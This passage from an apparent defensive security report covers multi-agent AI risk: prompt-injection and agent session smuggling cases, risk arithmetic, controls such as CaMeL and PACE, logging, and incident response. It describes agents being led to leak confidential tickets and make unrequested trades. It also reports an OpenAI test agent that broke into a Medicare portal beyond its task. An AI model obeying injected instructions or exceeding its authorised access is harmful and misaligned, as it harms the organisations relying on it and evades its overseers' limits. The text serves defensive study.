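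Costello then created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but not read other people's. This user submitted a ticket with instructions to copy the text of a confidential ticket into the new one, and to find another agent if necessary. When the administrator asked the first agent to sort the ticket, it recruited the second, which copied the confidential text to where the user could read it. In other tests, Costello got the agents to make a user an administrator and to email records to an outsider.

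The access controls worked as designed. The agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who started the job, not those of the user who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The default settings group agents deployed in the same place into one team and let them discover each other, often without the customer realising. The attack requires tools that can act without a person's approval.

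ServiceNow replied that this was intended behaviour and updated its documentation. Costello agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default settings. AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, so it has an interest in publicising the risk, but its account of the settings is specific enough for customers to check.

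In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described "agent session smuggling", in which an outsider's agent exploits the way another agent remembers their conversation. The team built a financial assistant that sent requests for market news to a malicious research assistant. Before delivering the news, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant's answers revealed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation.

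In a second demonstration, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy 10 shares that the user hadn't asked for. In a typical chatbot, the user would have seen only the news summary.

Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A, the Google-created standard that the agents used to communicate. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents*, written in coordination with a team at Google, likewise attributes the risks to how companies implement and use the standard. Signed agent cards would prevent impersonation, but Unit 42 points out that they don't stop someone from subverting a trusted agent.

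The team considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents, as at the manufacturer. That is reasonable for this attack, which requires the target to communicate with a malicious agent. But the ServiceNow agents also belonged to a single organisation, and a ticket was enough to make them act against its interests.

None of these cases was a criminal attack on a company. The experiments by Triedman and colleagues, Safin and colleagues, and in the AgentWorm paper used laboratory systems. Microsoft's platform was live but internal and isolated. AppOmni used its own accounts and tickets to attack a real product, and Unit 42 said it had not seen session smuggling in the wild. The procurement scenario is invented. Together, the cases are strong evidence that a compromise can pass between agents, but they don't show how often criminals make this happen.

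### Calculating the risk along the chain

An assessor can combine the success rates at each step to estimate the risk for the whole chain. Suppose that 2% of hostile emails hijack A, that B follows half of the malicious summaries it receives, and that C makes 40% of the fraudulent payments B requests. These rates are invented. The chance that one hostile email produces a payment is then:

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.004, or 0.4%

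If each email has a 0.4% chance of producing a payment and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one payment in 1,000 emails is 1 - 0.996^1000, or about 98%. On average, the attacker would receive four payments, worth up to $40,000 under C's limit.

If a fourth agent stopped half of the remaining attacks, the chance of at least one payment in 1,000 emails would still be about 86%. The risk changes more when an attack skips an agent. An instruction on a web page goes straight to B, so if B followed such instructions half the time, the payment rate would be 20% for each such page it opened, 50 times the rate for an email.

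The 98% depends on the attempts being independent, which is more realistic if the criminal varies the wording of the emails.

### Why agents on the same model can fail together

The multiplication is correct only if each rate applies to the attacks that reach that agent. The 50% for B must be the share of malicious summaries that B follows when the summaries come from emails that have already hijacked A. An assessor who tests B separately, with different attacks, measures a different rate.

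The difference can be large if A, B and C run on the same model. An email that hijacks A has wording that this model tends to follow, and A's summary may keep the parts that made it work. B has the same weaknesses, so it is more likely to follow this summary than an average summary. The same applies to C.

Suppose B follows 90% of the summaries from emails that hijacked A, and C makes 90% of the resulting payments. The chance of a payment is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1.6% per email, four times the earlier estimate. The chance of at least one payment in 100 emails rises from 33% to 80%. Testing each agent separately could still give rates of 2%, 50% and 40%, because those tests used a different mix of attacks. In the worst case, every email that hijacks A leads to a payment, and the rate for the chain is 2%.

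The evidence for this effect is mostly indirect. Triedman and colleagues found that the web attack in AutoGen worked in 88% to 100% of runs with GPT-4o-mini but in 33% to 60% with Gemini 1.5 Flash, so a weakness in one model can affect a whole system.

Another test mixed two models in CrewAI. The web attack that took control of the computer worked in 62% and 43% of runs when all the agents used the same model, and in 30% and 17% when the orchestrator used a different model from the rest. This fits the idea of shared weaknesses, but the pattern didn't hold for every attack, and one type of data theft worked best on a mixed system.

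Using different models may therefore help, but it doesn't make the agents independent. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that worked on the strongest model often worked on the others too.

Multiplying can also overstate the risk. If testers give B the attacker's full text, they may measure a higher rate than they would with A's shorter summary. The length of the chain can matter too. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), an attack on one robot affected the second every time in a team of two, but only 60% of the time in a team of three. The three-robot result comes from only five runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a rate measured in one chain may not hold in another.

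### Following a marked instruction

Testing the chain as a whole is the most reliable way to measure the risk. The manufacturer can make copies of A, B and C, connect them as in the real system, and replace the bank with a program that records payments without making any. Testers then plant a harmless instruction at each entry point and record how far it travels.

The instruction could be to pay one cent to a test account, with a different account number for each entry point. If a payment request for account 0017 reaches C, the testers know it started in, say, an email attachment. Triedman and colleagues used a similar method. When their system was about to run the malicious program, it wrote a unique string to a file instead.

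The marker should be part of the requested action, not just the wording. Microsoft's "onboarding buddy" rewrote the whole request, so a search for the original phrases would have found nothing. An account number is more likely to survive a rewrite because the payment can't reach the right account without it.

Testers should start at every untrusted input on the map, including the descriptions of outside tools. They should also start in the middle of the chain, by writing directly to the queue as if A were already hijacked, and by sending C a request as if B were. The results might look like this, again with invented numbers:

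| Where the instruction starts | Attempts | Reached the queue | B sent a request to C | C paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier email | 1,000 | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Web page that B opens | 100 | Not on this path | 30 | 12 |
| Directly in the queue | 100 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Directly to C | 100 | Not on this path | Not on this path | 40 |

In the last two rows, B's rate is 50% and C's is 40%. Multiplying these rates by the 20 successful emails out of 1,000 predicts four payments, but the first row shows 16. B followed 18 of the 20 summaries that came from those emails, which suggests that A and B share a weakness.

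At a rate of 0.4%, testers working from the start of the chain would have to send about 750 emails for a 95% chance of seeing one payment. From the queue, where the rate is 20%, they would need only 14 attempts. A practical middle option is to save the summaries that A writes when an email hijacks it, and give each one to B many times. This takes less effort than sending more emails, and it tests B on the text it would really receive.

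A one-cent payment may attract less suspicion than a false invoice for $9,400, so the testers should repeat the successful attacks with realistic amounts on the same isolated copy. They should also try ordinary mistakes, such as an invoice with two digits swapped. If C pays the wrong amount, it has no effective check on B's requests, whether or not there is an attacker.

Each test needs a limit on messages and model calls, since an instruction that loops can run up a large bill. Afterwards, the testers should restart the agents and give them ordinary work. If the marked account number appears again, an agent has saved the instruction, and a test that looked only for payments on the first day would have missed it.

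## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The manufacturer should expect some attack on its agents to succeed eventually, however carefully it tests them. An assessor should therefore check whether each control still holds when the model obeys the attacker. Pirch and colleagues borrow this approach from operating systems, which must stay secure even when a user falls for a phishing email and runs a malicious program. They argue that an agent's runtime should treat the model as that kind of user.

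Input filters and model training don't limit the damage once a model obeys malicious instructions. A filter tries to remove those instructions before the model reads them, and training makes the model less likely to follow them. Both are still worth having because they reduce the number of attacks that other controls must handle. However, attackers who adapt get past most of these defenses, and a strict filter also blocks some legitimate emails. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) considers a 99% detection rate a failing grade in security because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%.

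### Credentials

The damage a hijacked agent can do with a credential depends on what the credential gives access to and how long it works. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to replace permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job is complete, and to issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them. A criminal who steals an expiring credential cannot use it after the job ends.

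Narrow permissions limit what a hijacked B can do during the job, when the key's short life doesn't help because the key is still valid. If B needs one supplier's record to check an invoice, the company could issue a key that opens only that record. This requires an extra service to issue the keys, and B stops working whenever that service fails.

The company can also avoid giving B the key at all. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar describes a setup where the agent asks for an action by name, and a separate program gets the key from a vault, makes the request and returns only the answer. This fails if the agent writes the web request and the program only attaches the key, because a hijacked agent can address the request to the attacker's server, and the program will send the key there.

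McKerchar's remedy is a sealed tool. The program builds the whole request from a fixed template, and the agent can fill in only a few values, such as a supplier number. Someone then has to write a tool for every use, and the agent can't improvise. A sealed tool also doesn't prevent misuse of the action it offers, so C could still pay the wrong supplier without seeing the bank key.

### Outbound traffic

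An egress allow-list is a list of the outside addresses an agent may contact. A firewall or proxy outside the agent blocks requests to any other address, regardless of the model's output. For B, the list could contain the websites of the company's suppliers.

A permitted channel can still carry stolen data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a company that allows outgoing email, where a hijacked agent can put private data in a plausible message. Pirch and colleagues write that the restrictions have to cover web browsing, email, messaging and the command line, since an attacker can use whichever channel remains open. Of the four agents they examined, only NemoClaw filtered network traffic this thoroughly.

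Someone has to update the list whenever a supplier changes its website, and an agent that does open-ended research can't work with a short list. The list also doesn't control what B reads on the permitted sites.

### Containers and virtual machines

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. Containers and virtual machines are two common kinds, and they differ in what an attacker has to break to get out.

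Programs in a container share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to memory, files and hardware. A flaw in the kernel can let code in one container take over the host and everything else on it. A virtual machine has its own kernel running on simulated hardware, so an attacker who breaks that kernel needs a second flaw, in the software that simulates the hardware, to reach the host. Virtual machines generally use more memory and start more slowly, which is why many companies prefer containers.

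McKerchar cites a flaw called Copy.Fail as a recent example of the limits of a shared kernel. B runs code that a stranger's text may have influenced, so a virtual machine is the better choice if the host also holds anything valuable.

Many agent products come with a sandbox that is off by default, so an assessor should check whether it is on and what it covers. Pirch and colleagues found that one agent, IronClaw, sandboxed the tools it called directly but not those it reached through an MCP server. NemoClaw avoids most of this problem by putting the whole agent in the sandbox.

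Together, these controls would considerably reduce B's reach:

| Control on B | What a hijacked B loses | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A key for one record and one job | Access to the other supplier records | Misuse that record |
| An allow-list of suppliers' websites | The ability to send data anywhere else | Send data to a listed site |
| A virtual machine | An easy way to attack the host | Use all of its own tools |

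None of them stops B from asking C to pay a fraudster, because requesting payments is part of B's job.

### Rules that decide each call

Stopping a bad payment request requires examining the request itself. A policy check is a program between the agent and its tools that examines each call and decides whether it may run. The six agencies recommend running this check on every request, not only at start-up.

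The rules can depend on who is asking, what action they want, what it would affect and under what conditions. For C, besides comparing account numbers with the vendor database, the check could require an unpaid order that matches the payment amount. The check reads the order and the database directly instead of relying on C's description of them. Ordinary code applies the rules, so persuasive wording in an email makes no difference.

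Someone has to write these rules and keep them up to date, including the exceptions. A rule that requires an exact match would block a legitimate invoice for a partial delivery. McKerchar suggests first running the rules in a mode that only records what they would have blocked. The rules will still miss anything the people who wrote them didn't anticipate.

The check must also run where the agent can't change it. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that controlled access to files had the same privileges as the code that processed outside input. They also warn that a malicious skill can replace the program behind a trusted tool's name. The check would then approve the trusted tool, but the computer would run the replacement.

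### Separating reading from acting

The agencies recommend using separate agents for reading and acting. The manufacturer already does this, since agent A reads the suppliers' emails and agent C makes the payments. The separation doesn't help much, because agent A passes free text to agent B, and that text can contain an instruction.

Replacing the summary with a form would help. A could enter a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, and the queue would reject anything else. A hijacked A could still enter a false amount, but it couldn't tell B that someone had already approved the payment. But a person would have to handle any request that doesn't fit the form, such as a supplier asking to split a delivery.

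McKerchar cites the Agents Rule of Two, a rule of thumb that an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems and change things outside itself. B's requests to C can contain a stranger's words. If C's owner counts those requests as trusted input, C seems to comply with the rule even though the whole chain does all three things. The manufacturer should therefore apply the rule to the whole chain.

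*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a stricter separation within a single agent. A privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's output by a label, such as "email summary 1", without seeing its contents.

### One request through CaMeL

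Although the quarantined model in this design can't take actions, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that an attacker can still make it return a false value, such as the wrong email address, which the agent then uses. They designed CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") to close this gap by tracking where each value came from.

Willison illustrates CaMeL with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Suppose an attacker has planted an instruction in that email to use a different address and attach the payroll file. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

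1. The privileged model reads the user's request, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, gets Bob's address from it and sends him a message with a fixed subject and text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and tags the contents as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and must return an email address. The attacker can make it return the wrong one. But the attacker can't add an attachment, because this model has no tools and the program is already written.
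4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter applies a rule that the recipient must be someone the user trusts. It would send a message to Bob's known address, but the attacker's address is unknown, so it asks the user first.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case mathematically. The injected text can't change the message's subject or body, and the address keeps its untrusted label.

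The fixed program protects the sequence of actions. The tags protect the values in those actions, but only if someone has written a suitable rule. Willison notes that the DeepMind researchers list the work of writing and maintaining these rules as a limitation, along with the burden on users who have to approve exceptions.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before any tool runs. It maps every path the program could take and tests each one against the rules. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path as an example and can write a better program. Checking in advance avoids stopping halfway through a job, but it can reject some safe programs because it simplifies how loops behave.

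One of their rules forbids any money transfer whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. At the manufacturer, this would block nearly every payment, because invoices arrive by email. B could instead take the amount and account number from the company's own records, and use the email only to find the right order. Even then, the rule would need an explicit exception, because the email determines which record B looks up. With that exception, an attacker could at worst make the company pay a genuine supplier for a genuine order at the wrong time.

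### CaMeL in a chain of agents

Protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't fully protect a chain of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, all using CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another sent notifications, and an orchestrator coordinated them. The user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

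The first two agents followed their original programs. The orchestrator then put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' data to the outsider. The same could happen when B takes its next job from A's summary.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into instructions and data that the receiving agent's privileged model can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains anything derived from a tool's output. At the manufacturer, B's instruction would be a fixed sentence such as "check this invoice against its order", and A's summary would be sent as data.

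Peters-Gill and colleagues measured attacks on one benchmark and success at ordinary tasks on another:

| Measure | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, average of five models (12.9% with no defence) | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Change in task success, average of five models | -21.6 points | -24.8 points |
| Change in task success, two strongest models | -13.4 points | -14.3 points |

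The loss is large, though smaller for the better models. The privileged model has to write its program before seeing any data, so it can't adjust when a tool returns something unexpected.

The 0.0% is less impressive than it looks, because one of the five models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack in the benchmark without any defence. The design is a better reason for confidence, because it keeps untrusted text out of the instructions whatever the attack. But untrusted data can still determine which of the program's planned branches runs. The tests also used no rules about data, so a false account number could have passed through as an ordinary value.

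In 2026, McKerchar found that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern. A company that wants this protection today will probably have to build it.

### PACE and ToolGuardian

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide what to do as it goes and examines each tool call immediately before it runs. One check traces whether protected or untrusted data has influenced the call. The other lists the call's effects and compares them with what the user's request authorises, which the model's output cannot extend. A request to check one invoice, for example, does not authorise uploading the supplier database.

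They compared PACE with their own run of CaMeL on AgentDojo, the test framework that CAISI used. Each cell shows the success rate of the most effective group of attacks, followed by the success rate on legitimate tasks:

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% / 62.6% | 0.3% / 35.1% | 0.0% / 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% / 75.7% | 28.1% / 60.0% | 5.1% / 75.3% |
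| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% / 73.8% | 36.1% / 57.0% | 8.1% / 72.1% |

PACE did better on both measures, but the developers of a new defence may not configure an older one as well as its own designers would. Published estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task performance also vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent, but in this comparison it lost between 16 and 27 points. A company should therefore measure the reduction on its own tasks.

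Li and colleagues also tested the two checks separately, on a smaller set of cases with the Qwen model. Each check alone stopped every AgentDojo attack, but task success fell from 76.8% to 13.6% with data tracing and to 64.6% with effect checking. Much of an agent's useful work involves untrusted data, so a defence that blocks every action such data has touched also blocks much of that work.

With the full system, task success fell by at most three percentage points on any complete benchmark. But in the smaller set of cases, task success on another benchmark, AgentDyn, fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. An automated attacker that adapted to its target succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without PACE and in none with it, although with only 30 cases, the attacker's true success rate against PACE could be about 11%.

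The paper's strongest security guarantee applies to a strict version of PACE, while all the experiments used a more permissive one. The permissive version can restore a call that the data check blocked, or repair a call without rechecking it. The paper therefore doesn't show that any single version has both the full guarantee and the small loss of task success.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) applies written logical rules both when a company first admits a tool and whenever an agent calls it. The rules can cover combinations of calls. For example, they can allow an agent to read a private file and to contact a website, but not to contact a website after reading the file.

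ToolGuardian gave the right answer in all 20 test scenarios, eight of which involved several steps. Its developers caution that the set is small and that they designed it together with the rules, so the result shows that the rules work as intended, but not that they would cover a real company's needs.

Deciding which tools to admit was harder. Ravindran and Deochake tested ToolGuardian on eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions of real ones. When it used descriptions, system activity and trial runs, it rejected six of the malicious tools and restricted all eight harmless ones without rejecting any. When it also analysed the source code, it caught a seventh malicious tool but rejected two harmless ones. Legitimate administrative tools often need the same powers that make a malicious tool dangerous.

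### Human approval

Human approval can stop a harmful action even when every model in the chain follows the attacker's instructions. The six agencies say the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an attacker could manipulate it into treating approval as unnecessary.

The agent also mustn't be able to forge the approval. McKerchar recommends tying each approval cryptographically to a single request, for example by having the approver confirm it with a fingerprint on a phone. The approval screen should show facts taken directly from the company's systems, such as the account number and whether the company has paid that account before. It shouldn't show B's summary instead, because the attacker may have written it.

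Human approval takes time and requires someone to be available. It is also less effective when people approve by habit. Willison notes that tiredness affects even experts, citing Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. McKerchar would let agents perform safe, frequent actions automatically and ask people only about rare and irreversible ones. The first payment to a new account is a good candidate for human approval because it happens rarely and the money may be hard to recover.

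Changes to an agent's own tools and permissions should need approval too. Otherwise an attacker could use one successful injection to install a malicious tool that remains after the conversation ends.

### Low-risk tasks or wider use

Experts disagree about whether controls like these are enough to let an agent do sensitive work. The six agencies would confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They argue that agents can behave unexpectedly, that an agent's parts interact in ways that are hard to predict, and that tests and standards are still immature. Until the tests and standards improve, they want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

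The agencies also suggest considering simpler ways to handle repetitive work. That advice suits the manufacturer, where an ordinary program could match most invoices with orders and leave the difficult ones to a clerk.

Others think good design can make wider use acceptable. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established operating-system techniques can mitigate many of the weaknesses they found, although some of what agents do remains insecure by design. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, highlights a paper by 11 authors from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. They would deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, and they think the added security is worth the lost flexibility.

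McKerchar argues that companies want agents that can read private data, understand outside information and take action, and that pilot projects fail when the restrictions are too tight. He also notes that no large company has yet had a widely known disaster. This is weak evidence of safety, because companies may have kept their agents away from dangerous work or failed to notice attacks.

In its comments to CAISI, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) recommended combining fixed controls with defences that use a model's reasoning. It also asked for research and guidance on agents' privileges and on reliability in high-stakes work. The Forum's members develop advanced AI and would benefit from its wider use, but the Forum doesn't claim the problem is solved.

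The two sides largely agree about the controls. The agencies recommend human approval before an agent takes a high-impact action, so they evidently expect some agents to come close to such actions. The two sides disagree mainly about how much to rely on the controls. Wider use is easier to defend when limits outside the model cap the worst loss and an assessor can test them. For example, a bank can enforce a payment limit on C, and the manufacturer can check that it works. Nobody can state the worst case for an agent with a command line on a computer full of saved passwords, so the agencies' advice is the safer guide there.

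### The manufacturer before and after

Suppose the manufacturer requires a person to approve C's first payment to any new account and has the bank reject any payment from C above $500. Clerks pay larger invoices themselves, as they did before the company had agents.

Assume that approvers catch 19 out of 20 fraudulent payments, so the share of B's fraudulent requests that C pays falls from 40% to 2%. The rates for A and B stay at 2% and 50%. The chance that one hostile email produces a payment is then:

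0.02 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 0.02%

Over 1,000 independent emails, the chance of at least one payment is 1 - 0.9998^1000, or about 18%. The attacker would receive 0.2 payments on average, worth $100 if each is for the full $500.

| Controls on C | Chance of any payment in 1,000 emails | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None, apart from the $10,000 limit | 98% | $40,000 |
| $500 limit only | 98% | $2,000 |
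| Approval of new accounts only | 18% | $2,000 |
| Both | 18% | $100 |

All of these rates are invented, so the table shows how to compare controls and doesn't predict losses. The approval makes a payment less likely, and the lower limit makes each payment smaller.

If approvers became careless and accepted half of the fraudulent payments, C's rate would rise to 20%. The chance of at least one payment would return to about 86% and the expected loss would rise to $1,000. The bank's limit would still hold, because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

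The approval also helps if A, B and C run on the same model and share its weaknesses, because a person isn't vulnerable to the same wording. If B followed 90% of the malicious summaries and C would have paid 90% of the resulting requests, the expected loss would be about $400 with approvers who caught 19 out of 20, compared with about $162,000 without either change.

The calculation assumes that each successful email produces only one payment. Once someone has approved a fraudster's account, it is no longer new, and C could keep paying it $500 at a time. The manufacturer should therefore ask the bank for a daily limit as well. With a limit of $2,000 a day, a fraud that nobody noticed for ten working days could still cost $20,000.

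## Detecting harm by an authorised agent and deciding when to reassess

Once the bank enforces the $2,000 daily limit on Agent C, the manufacturer's loss from a fraud depends mainly on how soon somebody notices it.

### Why harm by an agent is hard to notice

Security monitoring often looks for signs of a break-in, such as failed logins, unfamiliar devices or an account trying to open something it has no right to. A hijacked AI agent produces none of these signs, because its key and permissions are valid and its actions appear in the log under a trusted name.

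The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that detection software tuned to normal behaviour can miss an impostor using a trusted agent's identity until something clearly abnormal happens. A hijacked agent is even harder to spot because it is the trusted agent. The agencies add that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that tools may act in parts of the system the company doesn't monitor.

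An alarm for unusual payments offers limited protection. Suppose C makes 5,000 payments a month, two of them fraudulent, and the alarm catches 90% of frauds but also flags 1% of honest payments. It would raise about 50 false alarms for every two real ones, and a clerk who has dismissed 25 in a row may dismiss the next one even if it is real. A criminal can also keep each payment close to the usual size to avoid setting off the alarm.

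Better signals come from facts the attacker can't easily change. The manufacturer could compare its payments daily with the statements suppliers send to the accounts department, which would reveal an invoice that C paid to someone other than the supplier. It could also add a fake supplier to the vendor database. No real job involves that supplier, so any attempt by B to open its record deserves investigation. This would detect an agent that searches the database, but not one that misuses the record it was supposed to open.

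### What to record for each payment

Each agent's log covers only its own step, so the manufacturer needs a record that connects C's payment to the email that started it.

Suppose C pays $480 to a fraudster's account that a tired clerk had approved two days earlier:

| What to record | C's ordinary log | A useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Action | $480 to account ending 0962 | The same |
| Input that led to it | Request 2207 | Request 2207, the queue item behind it, the original email, and any web pages B read for the job |
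| Delegating agent | B | B, working on an item from A |
| Permission used | C's bank key | C's bank key, the $500 limit and the clerk's approval of the account |
| Result | Payment sent | The bank's reference number and the matching ledger entry |
| Versions in use | Nothing | The model, instructions and tool descriptions of all three agents |

To connect these entries, the software that receives the email can give it a job number, which each agent's runtime copies into every request and log entry. The runtime should write the record because a hijacked model might leave out the important part. The agencies advise keeping logs where agents cannot write to them, and checking agents' reports against independent system logs. For C, the independent logs would include the bank's list of payments.

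They also want a record of each delegation and its expiry date. For the manufacturer, the record would show who allowed B to send payment requests to C and when that permission ends.

Even a complete record shows only what the model read, not which sentence caused it to act. An investigator can test a suspicious sentence by giving an isolated copy of B the same inputs many times, with and without that sentence. If the copy requests the payment in 18 of 20 runs with the sentence and in none of 20 without it, the sentence very probably caused the original request. This test needs the same model version, which is one reason to record the version.

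Such records take up a lot of space and contain private emails, so they need protection of their own. The company can save space by storing each document once and referring to it by number. It should record which key an agent used without copying the key. No format for these records is settled, and Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the Partnership on AI, Splunk and CSET all told NIST that standards for logging and monitoring agents are underdeveloped.

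### When a permitted action counts as an incident

Most organisations have a security incident plan that sets out what to shut down and whom to tell. Before they can use it, someone has to decide that an incident has happened, which is harder when the agent had permission for what it did.

US federal agencies take their definition of a security incident from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA). The definition covers events that endanger information or a computer system "without lawful authority", and events that violate the law or security policies. NIST's guide to incident response, SP 800-61, uses the same definition. Anthropic and Microsoft object that these rules do not fit an authorised agent, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam, who list updated definitions among the commenters' proposals but give no replacement wording.

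The federal definition probably covers the $480 payment if a criminal hijacked B, because the criminal had no authority. But if B misread an invoice, C had permission to pay and nobody broke in. The payment looks the same in both cases, so a team that has to establish the cause before declaring an incident may lose days.

The policy part of the definition partly solves this. If the manufacturer's written security policy states what each agent may do, any action outside that scope violates the policy, whatever the cause. The manufacturer could then declare an incident whenever an agent makes or attempts a payment, change or disclosure outside its scope. That would include many small mistakes, so the manufacturer would also need severity levels based on the possible loss, whether anyone can reverse the action, and whether it could happen again.

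Official descriptions of the threat have begun to include harm that no attacker intended. The Australian Signals Directorate, which runs the Australian Cyber Security Centre, wrote in its 2026 threat report that new threats had come from "the unintended actions of AI agents", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*.

### What to do first

At a NIST workshop on AI incidents, Robert Saul, who leads an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued that the existing planning cycle still works but must cover new assets and new kinds of failure. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity agreed that the cycle still applies, but listed points where agents cause current plans to fail. These are the speakers' opinions, not NIST guidance.

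Suppose a supplier phones to ask why it hasn't received $480, and a clerk finds that C paid an account the supplier doesn't recognise. The manufacturer should respond in this order:

1. **Revoke the credentials.** The manufacturer asks the bank to cancel C's key, which stops further payments whatever caused this one, and to try to recall the $480. Deleting the key from C's machine isn't enough, because someone may have copied it. It then cancels A's and B's keys too, since nobody knows yet where the problem started, and tries each old key to confirm that it no longer works.
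2. **Stop the downstream agents.** Cancelling B's credentials doesn't withdraw the requests B has already sent. Using the map of each agent's reach, the manufacturer pauses every agent that acts on B's output, holds their waiting jobs and cancels any payments the bank has scheduled.
3. **Preserve the record.** Before anyone restarts an agent or rebuilds a container, the manufacturer copies the logs, the queue, the agents' memory files and the containers' disks to storage that no agent can change.
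4. **Trace the affected systems.** Investigators work backwards from the payment to the email, then forwards from the email to everything else it influenced. They also look for other messages from the same sender and for instructions saved in an agent's memory.
5. **Notify outside parties.** The bank already knows. The manufacturer also tells the supplier, anyone whose data may have leaked, and the provider of any product the attacker exploited.

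For the first step, Lambros argues that containment has to restrict what an agent is authorised to do, rather than isolate sections of the network. B and C communicate over an approved connection, so a firewall would not normally block a fraudulent request between them. Saul points out that it is difficult to decide whether to stop an agent halfway through a job. If C has paid an invoice but not yet recorded the payment in the ledger, it might pay again when it restarts, so someone has to check the unfinished jobs before restarting it.

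The third step depends on preparation. James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike described AI systems as short-lived and often unlogged. Lambros said investigations fail unless a company has already captured what it needs to reproduce the agent's behaviour. The six agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it, which would have stopped the patching agent from erasing the firewall logs.

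If records are missing, investigators have to assume that the incident affected everything the agent could reach. The manufacturer can check beforehand whether its records are good enough by sending a marked test payment through an isolated copy of the system and timing how long staff take to notice it, cancel the keys and find the payment's source.

### The Medicare portal

A case in Australia shows how long these steps can take. In June 2026, an agent in an internal OpenAI test was researching public spending on medicine. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public.

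OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that the agent had used the portal's public reporting page to run commands on the server without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the timeline from documents the government gave to parliament in November:

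| Australian date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
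| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |

This case differs from an authorised agent harming the organisation that deployed it, because the agent had no permission to open the portal's internal files. But OpenAI faced a similar problem, since one of its own agents was doing an assigned task and the company found the breach only when it reviewed old test runs.

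Services Australia didn't find the breach either. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The delay mainly prolonged exposure. The flaw remained open for 88 days after the agent found it, including at least 34 days after OpenAI had documented the breach, and another intruder could have used it during that time. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the evidence so far showed no broader compromise, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At the manufacturer, where delay costs money directly, a fraud lasting 88 days would span about 62 working days and cost around $124,000 under the daily limit.

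OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon later told the hearing that the company had learned it was better to warn people even with partial information. A first notice can cover what happened, what remains unknown and what the recipient should check immediately. It should also go to a person who will act on it, since OpenAI's email sat in the public inbox for almost 36 hours.

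Evidence can also be lost if notice comes late. Services Australia was still reviewing its logs on 18 September, 91 days after the breach. An organisation that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had none left from June by then.

Searching old records is expensive. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review around 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and it had notified more than 100 organisations.

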